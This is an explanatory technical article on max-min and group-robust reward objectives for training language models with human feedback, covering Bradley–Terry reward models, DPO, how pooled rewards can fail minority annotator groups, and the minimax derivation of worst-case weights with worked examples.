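# Max-min and group-robust objectives for training language models on several reward models

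## Background: training a language model on human preferences

Max-min and group-robust methods train a language model when its users disagree about what makes a good answer, or when a good answer has to meet several standards. Developers usually train on one reward model, a learned function that scores a response by how much people would favour it, or on a weighted sum of several reward models. Max-min and group-robust methods instead raise the lowest score, which may be the score for the worst-served group of users or for the quality in which the model does worst. They change one part of an established procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and keep most of the rest.

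A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no further training, answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which researchers made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. When ChatGPT appeared, RLHF was the central part of this further training. By 2026 it is one of several stages, and developers also train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Preference training still strongly influences the model's tone, style and caution, which people can reasonably disagree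 about.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic pipeline. The team, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. This policy is also called the reference policy, because the later steps start from it and measure how far the model has moved away from it.

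Next, the contractors ranked the model's outputs on a set of 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team trained the model with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of human labels. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves. Labelers who had produced no training data liked the results about as much, but the team did not establish how the model would do with broader groups or on questions where people disagree.

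Why collect rankings and not scores? One reason, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note, is that people's relative judgements are often easier to gather than expert demonstrations. The price is that a comparison gives only the winner, and somebody has to decide how to turn winners into numbers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

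$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every response leaves all the predictions as they were.

To fit the reward model, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it to make the observed choices as likely as possible. With $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost, they minimize

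$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Confident mistakes by the reward model produce a large loss. The loss for a pair is 0.13 when the model scores the winner 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores the loser 2 points higher.

The standard method pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward $r$, and so treats disagreement between annotators as random noise around a shared reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time. Other work applies the Bradley–Terry model to each person separately. For example, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives each user a separate set of hidden utilities and assumes only that every user's choices are equally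 noisy.

### Maximizing reward without drifting too far

The last step looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The objective is the average reward of the policy's responses minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the new policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability.

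The penalty is included because the reward model is a proxy, accurate only for text similar to its training data. To study what happens when training moves the policy beyond such text, Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained small reward models on its ratings. As the policy trained against a small model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose at first and then fell, an effect researchers call overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

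Developers usually solve the problem by reinforcement learning, most classically with proximal policy optimization (PPO): sample responses, score them, and nudge the policy in small steps towards those that did well. But the problem also has an exact solution on paper,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this $\pi^*$ and rearrange. For each prompt, reward minus penalty comes to $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$.

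So the ideal policy is the reference policy, reweighted. If there are two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the rarer one has a reward 1 point higher, its probability rises to 23% at $\beta=1$, 86% at $\beta=0.25$, and above 99.9% at $\beta=0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. Developers cannot compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could produce.

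Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets around $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but the policy and the reference policy. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives

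$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimizing this loss trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update makes the winning response more likely and the losing one less likely, by an amount that depends on how wrongly the policy currently orders the two. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a similar method that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one to reduce overfitting. Lambert reports that DPO and its variants performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several controlled comparisons. Developers still use them widely because they are much simpler.

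### Several reward models at once

Nothing in the pipeline limits it to one reward model. A developer may want a response to be helpful and also safe, and may train a reward model for each. The usual way to use both is the weighted sum, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, write as

$$r_{\mathrm{sum}}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

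The weighted sum replaces the single reward, and the rest of the method, including the formula for the ideal policy, stays the same. A high enough score from one reward model can therefore make up for any shortfall in another. Liu and colleagues object mainly to the weights, because someone has to choose them before training, and changing them means training another model. Users also often cannot say how much honesty should count against harmlessness, for example in advice on a sensitive political topic. Liu and colleagues instead use a small network to predict weights for each prompt. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the weighted sum for some qualities and turns others into constraints that the policy must satisfy.

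The more radical alternative is to replace the weighted sum with the lowest score. Suppose two reward models score two answers. Answer A gets 9 from one and 2 from the other, and answer B gets 5 from both. With equal weights, A has the higher weighted sum, 5.5 to 5, but B has the higher minimum, 5 to 2. This comparison assumes that the two reward models score on a common scale, which the Bradley–Terry model does not ensure. Whether B is the better choice depends on what the reward models represent, and this differs across three strands of the literature.

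The reward models may represent groups of users or annotators, where the members of each group share one reward function. Answer A's score of 2 then measures how badly it serves some actual people, and choosing B is a decision about fairness. More data would not resolve the conflict, since both scores can be accurate, but knowing who is asking might. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of user and two responses, where each kind gets utility 1 from its preferred response and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of one half, while a policy that can tell the two kinds apart achieves 1. Fairness between groups is therefore hardest to achieve when one policy has to answer everyone in the same way.

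The reward models may also stand for objectives, qualities such as helpfulness and safety that the same user may want together. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes earlier work that trains separate reward and safety models. The two objectives conflict. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that aggressive safety tuning can make a model refuse harmless requests, and that tuning for usefulness can erode safety. Maximizing the minimum reward here is a way to balance the objectives, not to be fair to them, because helpfulness has no claim of its own to equal treatment. The argument for doing so is that an assistant with one very weak quality may be of little use, however strong the other is.

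Finally, the reward models may all estimate the same preference. Coste and colleagues trained an ensemble of five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. In this case A has one correct score, so at least one of the scores 9 and 2 is wrong. Taking the minimum guards against such errors, because as long as one model does not overrate a response, the others' mistakes cannot earn the policy extra reward. In experiments with a quarter of the training labels deliberately flipped, choosing the best of many sampled responses by the ensemble's average score still led to overoptimization, but choosing by the minimum did not. Under PPO, the minimum together with a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization, while a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which markedly reduced quality.

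The right amount of caution depends on how badly wrong the reward models could be. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average and the minimum are both limits of a single formula, $-\tau\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\tau}]$, where the expectation is over the ensemble's members. The formula approaches the average as $\tau$ grows and the minimum as $\tau$ approaches 0. For scores of 9 and 2, it gives 5.44 at $\tau=100$, 2.69 at $\tau=1$ and 2.07 at $\tau=0.1$.

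Research on max-min and group-robust training is about groups and objectives. Ensembles of reward models also use a minimum, but for a different purpose, and they apply it differently. Coste and colleagues take the lowest score for each response. A max-min objective first averages each reward over prompts and responses, then seeks the policy whose lowest expected reward is as high as possible. A group can therefore occasionally get a poor answer without being the worst-off group.

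Two 2024 papers introduced this approach for language models. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) fits one reward model per group and trains the policy on the reward of whichever group is worst off. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) uses no reward models and changes DPO to minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss. Its groups can be sets of people, but also topics or tasks, such as mathematics and physics questions.

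Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, but the abbreviation was already in use. A few months earlier, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, a substitute for PPO that needs less compute. A "group" in that algorithm is a batch of answers that the policy samples for one question, and the average reward of the batch is the baseline for judging each answer. The algorithm does not involve groups of users or the worst case. GRPO now usually means this algorithm, as it does for Hahami and colleagues. The names GR-DPO, which Ramesh and colleagues use for the version of their method built on DPO, and GR-IPO, for the version built on IPO, avoid the confusion.

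## How one averaged reward model can fail a minority

Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons does little harm if annotators disagree only by accident, but when some of them consistently prefer different answers, the fitted reward mostly follows the larger group. How serious this is depends on how much people's preferences differ, and on whether they differ between groups or only between individuals.

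### How much preferences differ between groups

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants chose their own topics, though the researchers steered some conversations towards values and controversies. The participants scored the models' answers from 1 to 100, and the ranking of the models depended on who was scoring. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation is due to chance, since the ranking also changed a good deal between random samples of 100 people.

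Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels of 100 people, each of which picks one model for everybody. Measured by the average satisfaction of the whole US sample, panels of white Americans did at least as well as representative panels, but they left non-white participants worse off, which the average did not show. There was also no model that nearly everyone liked. The one that US participants chose most often won only 45% of the time against the other models.

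Preferences between models may vary more with age than with ethnicity or politics. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the UK and the US compared 28 models in pairs. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. Ranks exaggerate differences in preference, though, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a slight difference in taste can move one of them several places.

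*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday prompts with answers chosen to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, and nationality explained less than one might expect. These value dimensions accounted for little of the variation between countries.

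The same work shows that developers can lose a minority's preferences before any averaging takes place. Developers usually collect comparisons between independently sampled model answers, which tend to be alike. Annotators cannot reveal a preference for an answer they never see, and no later choice of training objective can recover that preference. Only 15% of sets of four independently sampled answers contained one with traditional values. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators.

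Group membership can explain very little of the disagreement in attitude surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views account for about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. These figures suggest that people in the same group still disagree a lot, though the pattern could be different for preferences between model responses.

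A result from November 2026 fits less well with the case against a single reward. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward shared by all users, plus a personal correction for each user. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted unseen choices about 3 percentage points better than an existing reward model, which was 64% accurate. Removing the personal corrections changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The corrections brought no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

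The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. For synthetic users with opposed tastes, personal rewards predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared reward predicted 52%. The method also found opposed preferences that the researchers planted in the PRISM data. Eldagla and colleagues caution that they could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that their text representation does not capture. They also looked for differences between individuals, and a difference between age groups might not show in one person's choices but be clear in the pooled choices of thousands.

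Some disagreement also comes from individual annotators rating inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for such cases, so the count doesn't measure how common they are.

There is good evidence that people disagree, but much weaker evidence that they disagree along familiar demographic lines. The argument below therefore holds only if there are groups, however we identify them, whose members want reliably different things.

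### What pooling does to a disagreement

Take one prompt with two responses. Of the annotators, 80% belong to a majority that prefers response 1 with probability 0.9. The other 20% prefer it with probability 0.1. A developer who pools their comparisons sees response 1 win with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

If $\Delta$ is the reward of response 1 minus that of response 2, the reward model's expected loss is $-0.74\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.26\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. This is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.74$, so the fitted gap is $\log(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. Separate fits would give gaps of $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx +2.20$ for the majority and $-2.20$ for the minority. The pooled reward therefore understates the strength of the majority's preference and reverses the minority's. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person such a reward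 describes a "mythical user".

What pooling averages is probabilities, not rewards. The weighted average of the two groups' gaps is 1.32, not 1.05, and in other cases even the sign differs. Suppose the majority prefers response 1 with probability 0.7 and the minority with probability 0.01. The pooled probability is 0.56, so response 1 wins, with a fitted gap of +0.25. The average of the groups' gaps is −0.24, which favours response 2. The minority feels much more strongly, but a group that makes up 20% of the annotators can lower the pooled probability by only so much, however large the reward behind its choices. (This assumes that rewards mean the same thing in both groups. Gölz and colleagues study the resulting loss of average welfare under the name of distortion.)

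Reinforcement learning then widens the majority's lead. If the reference policy in the first example gives each response half the time, the trained policy at $\beta = 1$ gives response 1 with probability 74%, the same as in the pooled data. At $\beta = 0.25$ the probability is 98.5%. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 99.99%, so the policy almost never gives the response that a fifth of the annotators preferred.

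Chakraborty and colleagues treat the general case, in which group $u$ has share $\eta(u)$ of the data and preference probabilities $p_u$. The pooled reward model is fitted to the mixture $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$. A single Bradley–Terry reward can always match this mixture exactly when there are two responses, but with three or more the fitted reward is usually only the nearest approximation.

### The lower bound for a distinctive group

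From the mixture, Chakraborty and colleagues derive a minimum for how badly a pooled reward must fit a distinctive group. They measure the diversity of two groups $i$ and $j$ by the total variation distance between their preference probabilities, which for a single pair of responses is just the difference in the probability of preferring response 1. In the example it is 0.8. They also assume a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\psi$ is a vector of features of the text with length at most $D$ and $\phi$ holds the learned parameters. Their Lemma 1 reads

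$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}, \qquad \epsilon = \mathrm{Div}(u,j) - \max_{k\neq u}\mathrm{Div}(k,j) > 0,$$

where $\phi^*$ belongs to the pooled reward and $\phi_u$ to the reward of group $u$.

The proof picks the two groups that are farthest apart and calls one of them $j$ and the other $u$. Then $\epsilon$ is how much farther $u$ lies from $j$ than any other group does. The argument has three steps:

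1. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $u$ to the pool is at least the distance from $u$ to $j$ minus the distance from the pool to $j$.
2. The pool is a mixture, so its distance to $j$ is at most the weighted average of the groups' distances to $j$. Subtracting this leaves at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$.
3. A small change in the parameters can change the preference probabilities only so fast, at a rate of at most $4D$. A distance in probability therefore implies a distance in parameters.

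With two groups, $\epsilon$ is their diversity, and the first two steps are exact. For the minority in the example, they give $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, the distance from 0.10 to 0.74. For the majority, they give $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, the distance from 0.90 to 0.74.

The lemma depends more on how unusual a group's preferences are than on how small the group is. A small group whose preferences lie between those of larger groups has no positive $\epsilon$, so the lemma does not cover it. Among groups that are already small, size hardly matters, because the factor $1-\eta(u)$ rises only from 0.80 to 0.99 as the group's share falls from 20% to 1%.

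Theorem 1 carries the result over to the policy. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ by group $u$'s own reward model, minus the KL penalty. The alignment gap is $F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\mathrm{pool}})$, that is, what the group loses by getting the policy trained on the pooled reward and not the policy that would be best for that group alone. The published bound is

$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}.$$

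Here $\lambda$ is small if large changes in the parameters can leave the rewards almost unchanged, and $L$ is large if the policies give some responses very low probability. A small $\lambda$ or a large $L$ makes the guaranteed gap smaller.

The proof does not support this formula as printed. It first bounds the gap by the *square* of the parameter mismatch and then inserts Lemma 1, but squares only the denominator, $4D$, and leaves the numerator as it was. Repairing this step gives

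$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon^2\,(1-\eta(u))^2}{D^2},$$

a weaker bound, because $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is below 1. For the minority in the example the numerator falls from 0.64 to 0.41. Other steps have problems too. When the proof replaces policies by rewards, it drops the normalizing term $\log Z(x)$. The constant $L$ should enter squared, and the curvature of the objective is $\beta$, not 1 as the proof assumes. The constants in the bound are therefore not reliable, even after the repair.

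The qualitative claim survives, and there is a simpler way to get it. For any policy, reward minus penalty equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the ideal policy, as the derivation of that policy showed. The alignment gap is therefore exactly

$$\text{Gap}_u = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{pool}}\,\|\,\pi_u),$$

averaged over prompts. It is positive whenever the pooled policy differs from the one that group $u$ would have chosen. In the example, at $\beta = 1$, the gap is 1.16 for the minority and 0.10 for the majority. At $\beta = 0.25$ the minority's gap is 2.14, and as $\beta$ goes to zero it approaches 2.20, the whole difference in reward between the two responses. So a weaker penalty does make matters worse for the minority, but not without limit, as the factor $1/\beta^2$ might suggest. In the bound, $L$ grows at the same time and offsets it.

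### Is it an impossibility result?

Chakraborty and colleagues call Theorem 1 an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward. This description is fair if alignment means giving every group the policy it would have chosen for itself. But by that standard, any single policy fails when groups would choose different policies, whatever reward it was trained on.

At $\beta = 1$, a policy that gives each of the two responses half the time leaves both groups with a gap of 0.51. The minority's gap falls from 1.16, while the majority's rises from 0.10. The average gap, weighted by the number of annotators, rises from 0.31 to 0.51. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group will prefer this policy, but someone who cares about the average will not, and the theorem does not show which of them is right.

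Chakraborty and colleagues take the max-min objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, rather than deriving it from the theorem. They point out that a separate reward model for each group still leaves open how one policy should serve everybody. The theorem is a good argument against treating systematic disagreement as noise, but it would equally support answering each group differently, so the case for max-min needs a further premise about fairness.

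### A test with simulated annotators

To see the effect in a trained reward model, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. One group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. They mixed the groups in different ratios, trained a single reward model on each mixture, and measured how often the model picked the response that each group preferred.

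| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

These groups are more clearly divided than real ones. GPT-4 followed a single instruction for each group, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that language models exaggerate group differences even when they simulate ordinary survey respondents. Political views explained 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers about gender roles, compared with about 10% among real people. The table shows what happens when groups clearly conflict, but not how often such conflicts occur.

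At 10:1, the reward model's accuracy for the minority is below chance, so a policy trained on it would tend to move away from what the minority wants. Minority accuracy drops by 22 points between 1:1 and 2:1, and by only 7 more between 2:1 and 10:1. Majority accuracy rises by about 5 points between 1:1 and 10:1. The early drop in minority accuracy is expected from pooling the data, because when two groups hold equally strong and opposite preferences, the sign of the fitted reward gap flips as soon as one group passes half of the data, and further imbalance changes only the gap's size.

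A developer could easily miss this. The total in the table is the plain average of the two groups' accuracies, which gives the minority half the weight. Test data usually has the same mix of people as the training data, and at 10:1 the model's accuracy on such a test would be 0.689, slightly higher than the balanced model's 0.686.

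## The max-min objective and what its solution looks like

Max-min training changes one term of the usual RLHF problem. Write $R_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r_u(x,y)]$ for the expected reward of group $u$, averaged over prompts and over the policy's responses. Chakraborty and colleagues look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\min_{u}\,R_u(\pi)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],$$

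where KL is the divergence averaged over prompts. The egalitarian rule behind the minimum, for which they cite the economist Amartya Sen, tells society to make the utility of its worst-off individual as high as possible. They apply the rule to groups instead of individuals, so a badly served person in a well-served group does not affect the result.

The formula does not include the groups' shares of the population, so a group of 1% counts as much as a group of 99%. The formula is the same when $u$ runs over objectives such as helpfulness and safety instead of groups.

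### From a minimum to a set of weights

The ideal policy has an explicit formula when the objective is a single reward or a weighted sum of rewards. The minimum does not obviously have one, because it does not score individual responses. Which group is worst off depends on the policy's behavior across all prompts.

The way around this is to write the minimum as a choice of weights:

$$\min_u R_u(\pi)\;=\;\min_{w\in\Delta}\;\sum_u w_u R_u(\pi).$$

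Here $\Delta$ is the simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot fall below its smallest term, and a weight of 1 on that term reaches it. The problem is now a game. One player picks the policy, and an adversary picks the weights to make the score

$$J(\pi,w)=\sum_u w_u R_u(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

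as low as possible.

In this game the policy comes first and the adversary responds to it, by putting all the weight on whichever group is worst off. The reverse order would be much easier to solve. If the adversary had to commit to weights first, the policy player would face an ordinary weighted sum. But the order could matter, since whoever moves second knows more. In general

$$\max_\pi\min_w J(\pi,w)\;\le\;\min_w\max_\pi J(\pi,w).$$

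The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 and Sion generalized in 1958, gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. Roughly, $J$ must be concave in the policy and convex in the weights, and each player must be free to mix any two of their options. These conditions hold here. $J$ is linear in the weights. Expected reward is linear in the policy, since it is a sum of probabilities times rewards, and subtracting the convex KL term leaves a concave function. A mixture of two policies is also a policy. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) both use the theorem this way.

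One of the theorem's conditions holds for the set of all policies but may fail for a network of fixed size, which can represent only some policies and may be unable to represent a mixture of two of them. A trained model therefore only approximates the exact solution below.

After the swap, the inner problem is familiar. For fixed weights, the best policy is the reference policy tilted by the weighted sum of rewards:

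$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_u w_u r_u(x,y)\Big).$$

The score of this policy is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_w(x)]$, as in the case of one reward. So the adversary's problem is

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_w(x)\big],$$

and the max-min policy is $\pi_{w^*}$. The worst-case weights $w^*$ are the ones that make the normalizing constant smallest, on a logarithmic scale. The function to minimize is convex, so any local minimum is a global one, and it has only as many unknowns as there are groups. Wang and colleagues derive this for complete responses, with one set of weights for all prompts. Son and colleagues derive it for the next block of a partly written response.

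### A weighted sum that sets its own weights

The max-min policy is thus the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards. Unlike in the usual weighted sum, nobody chooses the weights in advance. They follow from the rewards, the prompts, the reference policy and $\beta$. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this is useful because the developer does not know beforehand which combinations of rewards are achievable, and so cannot tell whether fixed weights will leave one reward very low.

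At the optimal weights $w^*$, all groups with positive weight have the same expected reward, and any group with zero weight has at least that much. To see why, note that if the adversary increases $w_u$ slightly, the best achievable score changes at the rate $R_u(\pi_w)$, the expected reward of group $u$ under the current policy. If a group with positive weight had a higher expected reward than some other group, the adversary could lower the score by moving a little weight from the first group to the second, so the weights would not be optimal.

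This equalization also shows directly that the swap was valid. Only the groups tied for the lowest reward carry weight, so the weighted sum at $w^*$ equals the minimum. The policy $\pi_{w^*}$ therefore achieves the swapped game's value in the original game, and by the inequality above, no policy can do better.

It is easy to misread the weights as a measure of how much each group matters. A zero weight means only that a group does well enough from a policy designed for the others. Wang and colleagues found a case of this when they combined models trained to be helpful, harmless and humorous. The weight on humour went to about zero, because the model trained for harmlessness already scored well on humour. In another experiment, on film reviews, both objectives kept positive weight: 0.386 for positive sentiment and 0.614 for brevity. (They put the rewards on a common scale first, without which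 the weights could reflect nothing but the units.)

### An example with three responses

Take one prompt with three possible responses, no KL penalty, and two groups whose rewards are on a common scale.

| Policy | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Population average | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
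| C with probability 10/11, B with 1/11 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

A has the highest population average but gives the minority nothing. C is the best single response by the max-min criterion, though a lottery between C and B does better.

Let $w$ be the weight on the minority and $1-w$ the weight on the majority. The weighted scores of A, B and C are then $1-w$, $w$ and $0.6-0.1w$. The policy player can always obtain the largest of these, so the adversary chooses $w$ to minimize it. For $w$ below 4/9, A is best, and its score falls as $w$ rises. Between 4/9 and 6/11, C is best, and its score falls more slowly. Above 6/11, B is best, and its score rises. The worst-case weights are therefore 6/11 on the minority and 5/11 on the majority, where B and C tie at 0.545. This value matches the last row of the table, as the minimax theorem requires.

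The 80% and 20% shares did not affect this calculation. They affect only the population average, which is 0.545 for the lottery and 0.80 for A.

### Why the answer is a lottery

A policy that always gives C has an expected reward of 0.5 for the minority and 0.6 for the majority, so the minimum can be raised by giving up some of the majority's reward to increase the minority's. No single response achieves this, because always giving B would leave the majority with 0, but giving B occasionally does. Each percentage point of probability moved from C to B raises the minority's expected reward by 0.005 and lowers the majority's by 0.006. The minimum rises until the two are equal, which happens when B has a probability of 1/11.

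Without a KL penalty, maximizing a fixed weighted sum never requires a lottery. A mixture's score is the average of its components' scores, so at least one pure response always scores at least as well as the mixture. As $w$ increases, the best response jumps from A to C at $w=4/9$ and from C to B at $w=6/11$. The max-min policy maximizes the weighted sum at the second jump, but B, C and every mixture of them have the same weighted sum there. Even a policy that always gives B and leaves the majority with zero does equally well, so the worst-case weights alone do not identify the max-min policy.

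Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with three actions whose rewards for two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The worst-case weights are one half each. Under these weights the first two actions tie at 1.5, but always choosing the same one leaves one objective at zero. The max-min solution is to choose each of them half the time, which gives both objectives an average reward of 1.5. Park and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding a reward for randomness, which makes the policy for given weights unique. As this added reward shrinks, the policy approaches the max-min solution.

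The KL penalty has the same effect for language models. The next table shows the solution of the three-response example when the reference policy assigns each response a probability of 1/3.

| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Weight on minority | Majority reward | Minority reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.325 | 0.342 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.508 |
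| 1 | 0.311 | 0.346 | 0.343 | 0.552 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| 0.1 | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.449 | 0.508 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.908 | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

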